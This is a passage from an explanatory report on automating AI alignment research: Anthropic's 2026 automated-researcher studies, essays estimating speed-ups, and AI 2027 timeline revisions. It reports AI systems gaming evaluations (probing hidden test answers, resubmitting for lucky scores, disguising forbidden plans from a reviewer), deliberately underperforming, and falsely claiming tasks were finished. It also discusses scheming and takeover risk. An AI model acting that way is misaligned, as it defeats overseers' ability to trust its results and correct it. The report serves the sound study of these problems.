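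Some of the team's research has continued at Anthropic, which produced two studies of automated alignment researchers in 2026. Leike is an author of the first. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the safety researchers leaving OpenAI, is an author of both.

### Claude and the weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) addressed a problem that Superalignment had worked on in 2023, how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise an AI smarter than they are.

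In the main experiment, the student learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher often labelled the examples wrongly. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

**gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − teacher)**

For example, a teacher might be right 60% of the time, and a student trained on its answers might reach 75%. If the student would have reached 80% with correct answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's accuracy and its own potential, so it scores 0.75.

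Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Each copy could propose ideas, write code, train models and submit predictions for scoring, and the copies shared findings on a forum. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 for AI use and model training, or $22 an hour.

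The result is impressive, but it doesn't measure a speed-up. Nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, because the two researchers stopped after a week and were adjusting existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Claude could also submit an unlimited number of attempts.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the study, reports results for the two best methods on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 at judging mathematics and 0.47 at judging code, still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

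Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe a different one, which had scored 0.78. They suspect they applied it badly. They also say that Claude tends to exploit features of the particular models and data it is given, so success with small models may not carry over to large ones.

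When all nine copies of the AI in the study had the same starting point, they soon settled on similar ideas, so Trammell's worry about a hundred identical Einsteins was justified here. They made much less progress than copies with different starting points, though they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers. Giving each copy a different vague hint, such as to look inside the model or to reweight the data, was enough to keep their ideas varied, but a detailed workflow made them perform worse.

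Claude also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics task, it ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer, which was usually right. In the coding task, it ran the programs to see which ones worked. It also worked out some hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results, but Claude found new ones each time they patched the system.

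Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, said people's only meaningful role had been to propose research directions. But people also chose the problem, built the test and caught the cheating. Anthropic's next study tested the narrower claim about research directions by letting Claude choose its own.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a broader set of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to stop misbehaving in ten ways that public benchmarks already measure. Five copies of Claude worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each method they tried.

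The researchers tested each method on three to five benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, they measured how far the method moved the model from its untrained score toward a perfect one, as a percentage of that gap. The score for each failure was the geometric mean of these percentages, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A separate copy of Claude read the code and blocked methods that copied a stronger model or trained on benchmark data.

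For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The table gives the results from the first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

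| Failure | Gap closed by Claude's best method | Hours until Claude beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a stand-in for the real goal) | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | no human ideas |
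| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | no human ideas |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 7.4 |

Claude took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. That average includes reward hacking and social bias, two failures for which no human idea scored above zero. For the four failures where a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours.

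The human researchers had about as long as Claude needed, so the study doesn't show that Claude reached the same result many times sooner. Claude's advantage was that it could test a method, read the score and try again about 150 times per failure, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They add that picking the best of 150 noisy scores makes Claude's results look better than they are.

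Anthropic's summary makes the difference look even larger by comparing 85% of the deception gap closed by Claude, an average of its best methods from several runs, with 20% closed by the human researchers, an average of all six of their ideas. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. If Claude closed 82% of the gap, the best human idea closed about 68%, so Claude's lead over it was much smaller.

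Claude's cost advantage is clearer. Each copy cost about $4 an hour to use, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five copies working for 48 hours would cost $960, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. Claude could test about 150 methods for less than the cost of one human idea. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips that trained the models.

The improvements generalised fairly well. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark Claude had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always helped in longer conversations in which another AI, running an auditing tool called Petri, tried to provoke bad behaviour. When Claude worked towards only one benchmark instead of several at once, the result did not generalise.

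Chen and colleagues also tested whether Claude needed people to choose its direction. Claude did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that didn't. But every run drew on the same published research, most of it by people. For sycophancy, 98% of Claude's methods used one published technique. In a small test, removing the literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%.

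In a final experiment, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That set had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

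The 15,000-fold figure refers to the amount of training data, not the speed of research. Sonnet 5 was also working directly towards the Petri score that Anthropic used to compare the two models, while the normal procedure has to deal with many problems that this score doesn't cover. Even so, the experiment is the closest test so far of the step Superalignment depended on, in which one AI aligns a stronger successor. However, the gap in ability between the two models was small, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

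Chen and colleagues first claimed in their title that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. They later dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is a fairer description of what they tested.

### From benchmark scores to a multiplier

Neither study measured how long people and AI take to reach the same result, so a speed-up can't be calculated from either one. A score of 82% can't be converted into years of research, because closing the first half of a gap may take an afternoon and closing the last tenth may take a decade. The benchmark may also miss the most important part of the problem.

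The effect of even a huge speed-up on these tasks would depend on how much of alignment research they make up. By Amdahl's law, they would have to make up at least 90% of it for the whole field to speed up tenfold. Nobody has measured this share, so the essays that estimate a speed-up of 5x to 10x rely on judgement.

The tests were also unusually quick. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. If each test took two days, five copies of Claude would finish five tests in 48 hours instead of about 150 tests. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving but worry that it may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They didn't check whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

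Better benchmarks of safety research would help. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) notes that several benchmarks test how well AI can do capabilities research, but that those for safety research are narrow. AuditBench, for example, covers ways of auditing a model's alignment. frmsaul calls for a large, general benchmark that would show which safety tasks researchers can hand to which models, and would give AI companies a reason to compete on those tasks. Such a benchmark could show how well AI does each task, but people would still have to estimate how much of the field those tasks represent.

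A general benchmark might also reveal when a model deliberately underperforms. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has reported catching GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those cases Claude resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Claude still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

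### Research that has no score

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Forethought, divides the work that AI might take over into three types. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), they are:

- empirical research, which designs and runs experiments for a given idea of what to aim for;
- conceptual research, which works out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it;
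- direct alignment work, which makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data.

Carlsmith's division between empirical and conceptual work is similar, but Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual. In practice, benchmark design is closely linked to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. Claude's search for ways to use a weak teacher was empirical research, and Sonnet 5's training of Opus 4.8 was direct alignment work. In both studies, people did the main conceptual work, which was deciding what to measure.

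Cotton-Barratt expects empirical alignment research to become automated anyway, because it needs similar skills to capabilities research. Good measures would then be scarce. Direct alignment work could eventually include an AI that wants to be aligned and helps to correct itself. But developers would first have to judge whether it was well-meaning enough to be trusted with that, and there is no score for this either.

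Anthropic hopes to use progress on measurable problems to solve those that are hard to measure. If Claude found a reliable way for weak teachers to train strong students, Anthropic could use it to train AI systems to judge research that people find hard to judge. The strategy needs methods to transfer to models like Sonnet 4, so the failure to improve that model matters more than one disappointing test otherwise would.

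Leike was optimistic in 2023 because he thought it much easier to recognise good alignment research than to produce it. An AI critic could help by pointing out flaws, and he described a way to test whether it reported all the flaws it could detect. Researchers would plant a flaw in a piece of work, train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and see whether another copy mentioned the flaw when asked for a critique. If the model could detect many flaws that it didn't mention, people would know not to rely on its critiques. Filan objected that training might produce critics whose objections merely sound good to people. Leike agreed that the concern was important and suggested measuring the problem by training a model to deceive on purpose and seeing whether AI-assisted oversight caught it.

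These tests could expose a critic that doesn't report flaws it can detect, or a model that deliberately deceives people, but not flaws that neither people nor the model can recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is mainly about flaws of this last kind. It defines a class of tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. An AI trained on human approval of such work learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they tend to miss.

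AI may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. In impossible coding tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of cases GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. People can catch most errors like these today, but catching them will be harder when the task is to judge whether a safety argument holds.

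Even if every study is sound, combining the evidence is a separate problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 10% (0.2 × 50%, plus less than 0.1%), a hundred times higher. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce the chance of scheming, even though research would have sped up enormously as measured by the number of papers.

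Chen and colleagues consider their own tasks comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks measure whether a method works. That is a good reply for the ten failures, but someone still has to decide what a better score means for a more capable model in the real world, and a mistake there won't lower the score.

Most sciences correct such errors eventually. Physicists believed for decades that light waves travelled through an invisible substance, the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them to drop the idea. The UK researchers argue that alignment research may not get the chance to correct its errors, because the first clear sign of one could be a dangerous AI that a developer has already deployed. They suggest asking AI to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly. People would then have less to read, but they would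 have to trust the AI's choice of what to include.

Leike's greatest worry in 2023 was also that people wouldn't know how well they had done at alignment. He imagined a new system that is probably safe, though some experts still have doubts, with each week of delay costing its developer a billion dollars. The experts ask for another week, run more tests and find them inconclusive. Automated researchers could run those tests in an hour, but the results would settle the matter only if the experts agreed on what they meant.

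## Safety essays that estimate how far AI can speed up alignment research

Anthropic's 2026 studies tested AI on problems where results could be scored. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole, so the figures are estimates from essays and online discussions. Apart from Leike's figure of thousands of years of work a week, most are between 5x and 15x. Whether any of these speedups is enough depends on how much alignment work remains, which very few people have tried to estimate.

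### What a developer's lead would buy

The estimate of 15,000 simulated researchers, each working 15 times as fast as a person, starts from the lead held by a cautious group of developers, meaning the time competitors would need to catch up. The group can keep a six-month lead as long as it leaks nothing and moves as fast as its competitors. If it then spends those six months on alignment, each simulated researcher gets seven and a half years of working time.

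The number of researchers depends on the hardware. The author imagines a model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. The same chips could then run copies that together produce about 23 million tokens a second. At 100 tokens for each second of a researcher's work, that equals 230,000 people working at once, or about 15,000 people working 15 times as fast (before correcting for the longer working day). With a thousand times as much training compute, used over four months instead of twelve, there could be 1.5 million researchers, but each would still have only seven and a half years to work.

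The result is sensitive to the figure of 100 tokens, which the author more or less made up. Suppose the true figure is 1,000. If the extra tokens can be generated in parallel, the speed stays at 15x and the number of researchers falls to 1,500. If they must be generated one after another, the speed falls to 1.5x, and a six-month lead gives each researcher only nine months of work. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of an AI's thinking has to happen in sequence, which the calculation provides no evidence about.

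The 100 tokens also have to be safe. The author distinguishes between work that is safe and work that people can be confident is safe. A cautious developer would use only work that meets the second, stricter standard, so its real speed-up could be well below what its models could safely deliver. Alignment research done in advance increases the amount of work that developers can later hand over. Theft could cancel these gains at once, since a competitor that stole the model would have caught up.

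The author thinks even a fairly small lead could be enough for "a lot of alignment research" if everything went well. The calculation includes no estimate of how much research the group would need.

### Five to ten times faster without new ideas

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks AIs could plausibly speed up safety work by 5 to 10 times without matching human researchers. The AIs he describes can do machine-learning tasks of about a week on their own but have no really interesting ideas. OpenAI's research intern, which can do some tasks of a few days under human direction, is slightly less capable than these AIs.

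Greenblatt's estimate assumes that the AIs are cheap and fast enough and that people stay in charge. It mainly covers the kind of experimental work that safety researchers already do. Greenblatt says AI can speed up research without being as good as people at every part of it, but that deferring to AI would require it to be fully competitive with them.

With a 5x to 10x speedup, six months would yield 2.5 to 5 years of work. At the same speedup, ten years of work would take one to two years.

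One critic replied that a 5–10x speed-up would require week-long machine-learning tasks to make up more than 90% of the work. Under Amdahl's law, AI must do at least 80% of the work for a 5x speed-up and 90% for 10x, even if it finishes its share instantly. In practice, people also have to explain each task, study the details to learn anything from the result, and redo what the AI got wrong. If AI does 90% of the work and these steps take up a tenth of the time saved, research goes 5.3 times as fast. If they take up half the time saved, it goes only 1.8 times as fast.

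The deeper disagreement is about what alignment requires. The critic thinks someone has to deeply understand intelligence and agency, and doubts that week-long experiments are most of the work needed to get there. Greenblatt thinks that large amounts of ordinary research, done very well and at the right time, could lower the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5% without that understanding. The critic finds this 90% reduction implausible because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together, and Greenblatt agrees that the size of the reduction is unclear.

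Greenblatt also doubts that it makes sense to ask how much work is necessary to solve alignment. He has a long list of projects that would each help. The list is a reasonable way to choose projects, but it doesn't show how much research it takes to get from 50% to 5%, and therefore whether a 5x or 10x speedup would be enough.

Greenblatt has been more specific about the time available. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans for different levels of political will, from strong international cooperation in Plan A to almost no dedicated effort in Plan E. The last column of the table applies his separate 5–10x estimate.

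| Plan | Lead time for safety work | Work done at 5–10x |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 50–100 years |
| B | 1–3 years | 5–30 years |
| C | 1–9 months | 5 months to 7.5 years |

Greenblatt thinks people should mainly work on advancing Plans C and D. Under Plan C, even the longest lead combined with the highest speed-up would yield less than ten years' worth of work. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, so he doesn't expect even a decade of well-supported safety work to eliminate it.

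### Which fields speed up first

A large speed-up is less useful if capabilities research gets it earlier. One forecaster spent about a week ranking ten fields by how soon AI would make progress in each ten times as fast as it is with today's tools. The forecaster expects most areas of capabilities research to reach that speed before safety research does.

The ranking uses seven factors: typical task length, the need for original insight, available data, feedback quality, dependence on computing power, the risk of sabotage by scheming AIs, and companies' incentive to automate. A higher score in the table means a field should be easier to speed up.

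| Field | Type | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that helps models use tools and carry out long tasks) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Generating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Training after the pretraining stage | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
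| AI control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do) | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside models) | Safety | 5.53 |
| Better pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The average score is 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety. The two most heavily weighted factors, feedback and computing power, nearly cancel out. Safety fields average 3.4 for feedback, against 7.5 for capabilities, but 8.1 for computing power, against 4.5, because they depend less on it. Without the feedback factor, the averages would be 6.0 for capabilities and 5.9 for safety. The forecast therefore rests mostly on the claim that safety researchers can't easily tell whether they are making progress. Better measures of progress could change which area scores higher, and the forecaster recommends working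 on them.

The scores combine the forecaster's own judgement with ratings from three AI models. They don't correspond to dates, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean a delay of a month or several years.

The forecaster also calls the 10x threshold arbitrary, because cumulative progress is what matters. Suppose alignment research goes nine times as fast from 2028 through 2030, while a capabilities field keeps its old pace for two years and then reaches 10x in 2030. Over those three years, alignment would make 27 years of progress and the capabilities field 12, even though alignment never reached 10x. The forecaster expects fields to reach any threshold from 2x to 30x in much the same order.

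In the discussion, a commenter argued that feedback on capabilities research will get worse. Once an AI can do most week-long tasks, researchers will need a week or more to test whether a change has improved it, unless they find a quicker substitute. Pretraining researchers can use perplexity, but most other areas have no such measure. Many safety experiments could still use short tasks. The commenter acknowledged that safety researchers have always needed substitutes, because they could never run the most natural test, which is to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does. This is a good reason to doubt that capabilities research will keep its full feedback advantage over safety research, though a substitute that misses scheming is worse than one that slightly misjudges a model's coding ability.

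The forecaster also suggests that developers give safety researchers each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. At a 10x speedup, that month would be worth ten months of safety work.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI improves AI and one in which AI improves safety, and explains why it matters which comes first. In his account, the danger begins when a developer builds AI more capable than it knows how to handle safely. If developers automate only capabilities research, a few slow humans have to keep up with vast numbers of fast AIs. He calls this "a recipe for disaster" unless alignment turns out to need little work or developers hold back.

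The capabilities loop feeds itself directly, because a better model can do better capabilities research. A better alignment method adds research capacity to the safety loop only by letting people safely use a more capable AI, which someone has to build first. Carlsmith acknowledges part of this in a footnote, saying that holding back capabilities also stalls the safety loop. A pause would therefore lengthen the window but largely hold the speed-up at its current level. If developers paused when AI made alignment research five times as fast, work that would take ten years without AI would take two.

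Carlsmith's main milestone is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from Leike. Such an AI should be easier to align than a superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also build this AI first and have it help. They wouldn't have to hand everything over to it. Carlsmith suggests that they could review its work while it continued and step in only when they found a problem. This would keep human review from limiting the speed of the research, but only if people found mistakes before later work relied on them.

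Carlsmith thinks the hardest part of automating alignment research may be judging the research. Much capabilities research is easy to judge, because it succeeds if a number goes up. He would automate empirical alignment research first and use huge amounts of it to test ways of judging conceptual work, such as having AIs debate each other or point out flaws.

The limits of such methods are unclear. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of people with no training in physics could judge a new result in string theory, even with AIs to break the question into parts and debate them. A critic of the essay adds that AI reviewers are more useful when they find a problem, because a researcher can usually check a claim that an argument lacks an important idea but has little way to check a claim that nothing is missing.

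Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that the same trouble affects capabilities research. AIs that cheat on coding tasks or flatter their users also waste capabilities researchers' time, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem, and alignment researchers would benefit. But he cautions that mistakes in capabilities research might do less damage than mistakes in alignment research, that the fixes might come too late, and that a scheming AI could do honest work on capabilities while sabotaging alignment.

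Carlsmith gives no figure for the speed-up or for the work that remains. He writes in one footnote that making superintelligence safe "might be a ton of work", and in another he declines to say how much computing power and other resources would be necessary. Without these figures, his argument can show why alignment research should be automated but not whether automating it would be enough. He considers a lack of time one of the most serious ways to fail, and says that extra time would remain extremely valuable even after developers had safely automated the research.

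### Speeding up both at once

Some writers reply that faster AI progress needn't make the situation worse. The AIs that speed up capabilities can also speed up alignment, and if both go ten times as fast, neither gains on the other. What matters on this view is the ratio of the two speed-ups. The condition for finishing in time is

**alignment speed-up ÷ capabilities speed-up ≥ years of alignment work left ÷ years of capabilities progress left**

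Both kinds of years are years of progress at the pace before AI sped up research. The capabilities progress is the amount left before AI could scheme successfully, assumed in the table to be one year.

| Alignment speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Time available | Alignment work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1x | 12 months | 10 years |
| 10x | 2x | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10x | 5x | 2.4 months | 2 years |
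| 10x | 10x | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 5x | 10x | 5 weeks | 6 months |

The reply is right that equal speed-ups cancel out, but this means they are enough only if human researchers would have finished in time without AI. If ten years of alignment work and one year of capabilities progress remain, AI has to speed up alignment research ten times as much as capabilities research, whether the speed-ups are 10x and 1x or 100x and 10x.

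AI could speed up alignment research more than capabilities research if alignment depends less on computing power. Suppose AI multiplies the labour in both fields by ten, with compute fixed and a labour weight of 0.5 for capabilities and 0.7 for alignment. Capabilities research then goes 3.2 times as fast and alignment research 5 times, a ratio of only 1.6. With these weights, AI would have to multiply labour by 100,000 for the ratio to reach 10, which is far beyond the range in which the formula is reliable. If alignment research needed no compute at all, multiplying labour by 100 would be enough.

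A company could also raise the ratio by giving alignment a larger share of its AI labour. Raising that share from 5% to 50% would multiply alignment labour by ten and roughly halve capabilities labour. But companies now assign most of their human researchers to capabilities, and one sceptic sees no reason they would treat AI researchers differently while competitors are only a few months behind. A constant share wouldn't raise the ratio, but a defender of automated alignment replies that a constant 5% might be enough, since alignment labour would become more powerful as the problem got harder. That could be true if alignment is fairly easy.

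Even if AI sped up safety and capabilities research equally on average, there would be some extra risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that automated safety research goes badly wrong while capabilities research continues, and a 10% chance of the reverse. The first case could add up to ten percentage points to the risk of a takeover, while the second could offset this only by reducing whatever risk already existed.

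The ratio also leaves out everything that AI doesn't speed up. A government that needs three months to examine a safety case has enough time if the danger is a year away. If both kinds of research go ten times as fast, the year shrinks to about five weeks and the government can't finish the examination, even though the ratio is still 1.

### How much alignment work is left

None of the essays that estimate a speed-up also estimates how many years of alignment work remain. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that the work "might be 10% done", based mainly on progress in about the last five years. If those five years produced the whole 10%, another 45 years would remain at the same average pace. The table shows how quickly this figure changes with the share already done.

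| Share of the work already done | Years left at the recent pace | Speed-up needed to finish in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 190x |
| 10% | 45 | 90x |
| 20% | 20 | 40x |
| 50% | 5 | 10x |

At the top of Greenblatt's range, the remaining work would take six months only if alignment were already half done, and four and a half years if it were 10% done. A commenter on the essay objected that better tools and faster sharing of results are speeding the field up, and added that any figure would be hugely uncertain but would almost certainly show that alignment research needs to go faster, or preferably that developers should pause. The essay's author replied that many of these effects had already helped in the past five years.

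Researchers don't agree, even roughly, on how hard alignment is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* considers that it could take a project the size of the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, or that it could be impossible. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a graph of difficulty levels by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. It describes most current language models as already pretty well aligned, but future ones as very worrying.

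Others think little alignment work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, how much AI speeds up alignment research hardly matters. But the article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

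"Years of work" can also refer either to work that must happen in sequence or to work that can be divided among many researchers. In a toy model of the field, each promising approach would succeed, but only after its inventor had studied it for 30 years. Hiring a thousand more inventors would start a thousand more approaches without bringing the first success much closer, while AIs that thought 15 times as fast could finish one in two years. If the remaining work instead consists of many separate experiments, the number of AI copies would matter much more than their speed. Anyone estimating the work left therefore has to specify how much of it must happen in sequence.

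Some of the work may not be measurable in years. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that humanity could probably align a superintelligence if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But with a superintelligence, the first clear sign of a wrong theory could kill everyone. Faster research would shorten the hundred years but would not provide the retries. This objection is weaker if experiments on less capable AIs safely reveal the same mistakes, as the plan for automated alignment research assumes.

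Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, has doubts about that step. According to Reed's summary of an interview with him, Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they would keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Even if alignment research went ten times as fast from today until then, it would complete only 20 to 30 years of work, less than the 45 years implied by the 10% estimate. Irving wants developers to slow down now and fund a much wider range of theoretical and experimental research. At 10x, each extra month would add ten months of work.

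## The AI 2027 authors' revised dates and their plan to delay superintelligence

If safety research can't go fast enough, a plan can give it more time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, published a plan to delay superintelligence by ten years. By then its forecasters had moved the dates in AI 2027 later, and then earlier again. Four months after publishing the plan, they moved their dates so much earlier that the plan's central international deal would probably come too late.

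### Smaller speed-ups and a later date

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the eight-month-old models behind AI 2027 and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had. With middle settings, the old timelines model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032.

The new model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. The forecasters extend METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, and guess what length would suffice to replace the staff. They adjust the trend for slower growth in chips and hiring and for AI's own help with research. They also allow task lengths to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every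 length would have an infinite task length, which exponential growth never reaches.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and its length depends largely on how quickly AI acquires research taste. In the third stage, AI improves itself, and progress keeps accelerating if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, progress can fizzle out until more chips arrive.

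Most of the delay in the forecast came from how the new model treats AI's help before coding is fully automated. The old timelines model had not allowed for diminishing returns to faster researchers. Accounting for them made the early speed-ups smaller and the predicted date of the Automated Coder later. This modelling change moved the forecasters' views more than any new evidence did.

Lifland then added more time for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data, which moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032. The model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

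### Two updates in 2026

Coding agents improved faster than the forecasters had expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, and a second update in August moved it earlier again.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 | – |
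| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, both men shortened their estimated doubling time for task length from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also required an Automated Coder to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A threefold reduction is about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months on a simple exponential trend. Roughly a third of his shift therefore came from a judgement about what is enough to replace programmers.

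Nobody knows what task length is enough, or whether any finite length is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. One extends the growth of the leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning labour uplift for programming alone. They assume that the gain from AI (the uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals:

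**months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))**

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. These estimates put the Automated Coder 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months later, in May 2028.

The doubling time is the least certain input. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because one of the models in the surveys, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed slower growth. With 3.5 months instead of five, the Automated Coder would arrive in November 2027.

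The full model gave similar dates whether Kokotajlo used task length, uplift or revenue, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three himself. The forecasters concede that their existing views may have influenced their choices without their noticing, though they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs.

They also judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. AI's contribution to research speed was much further behind than most other measures. From August onwards, their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

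### Where the 1.7x comes from

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making overall capabilities progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The figure matches AI's part of METR's 1.9x, if AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 above the old pace:

**1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7**

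With METR's rounder figure of 2x, AI's part would be 1.8x, or 1.74x if the causes multiply instead of adding (2 to the power 0.8). These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. Applying the same 80% share to METR's range of 1.3x to 3x would put AI's part between about 1.2x and 2.6x.

In the August update, Kokotajlo had used the same number for labour uplift, drawing on Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made researchers 1.7 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight, and software makes up half to two-thirds of progress, that uplift makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. By the reasoning Cotra applied to a full doubling, AI has to make researchers about four to six times as fast to speed up overall progress by 1.7x.

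The forecasters had not expected this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team, their August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. The December correction had lowered the model's estimates of early speed-ups, but METR's evidence suggested that those speed-ups were large. The old model's dates now look more accurate, although the reasoning behind them was wrong.

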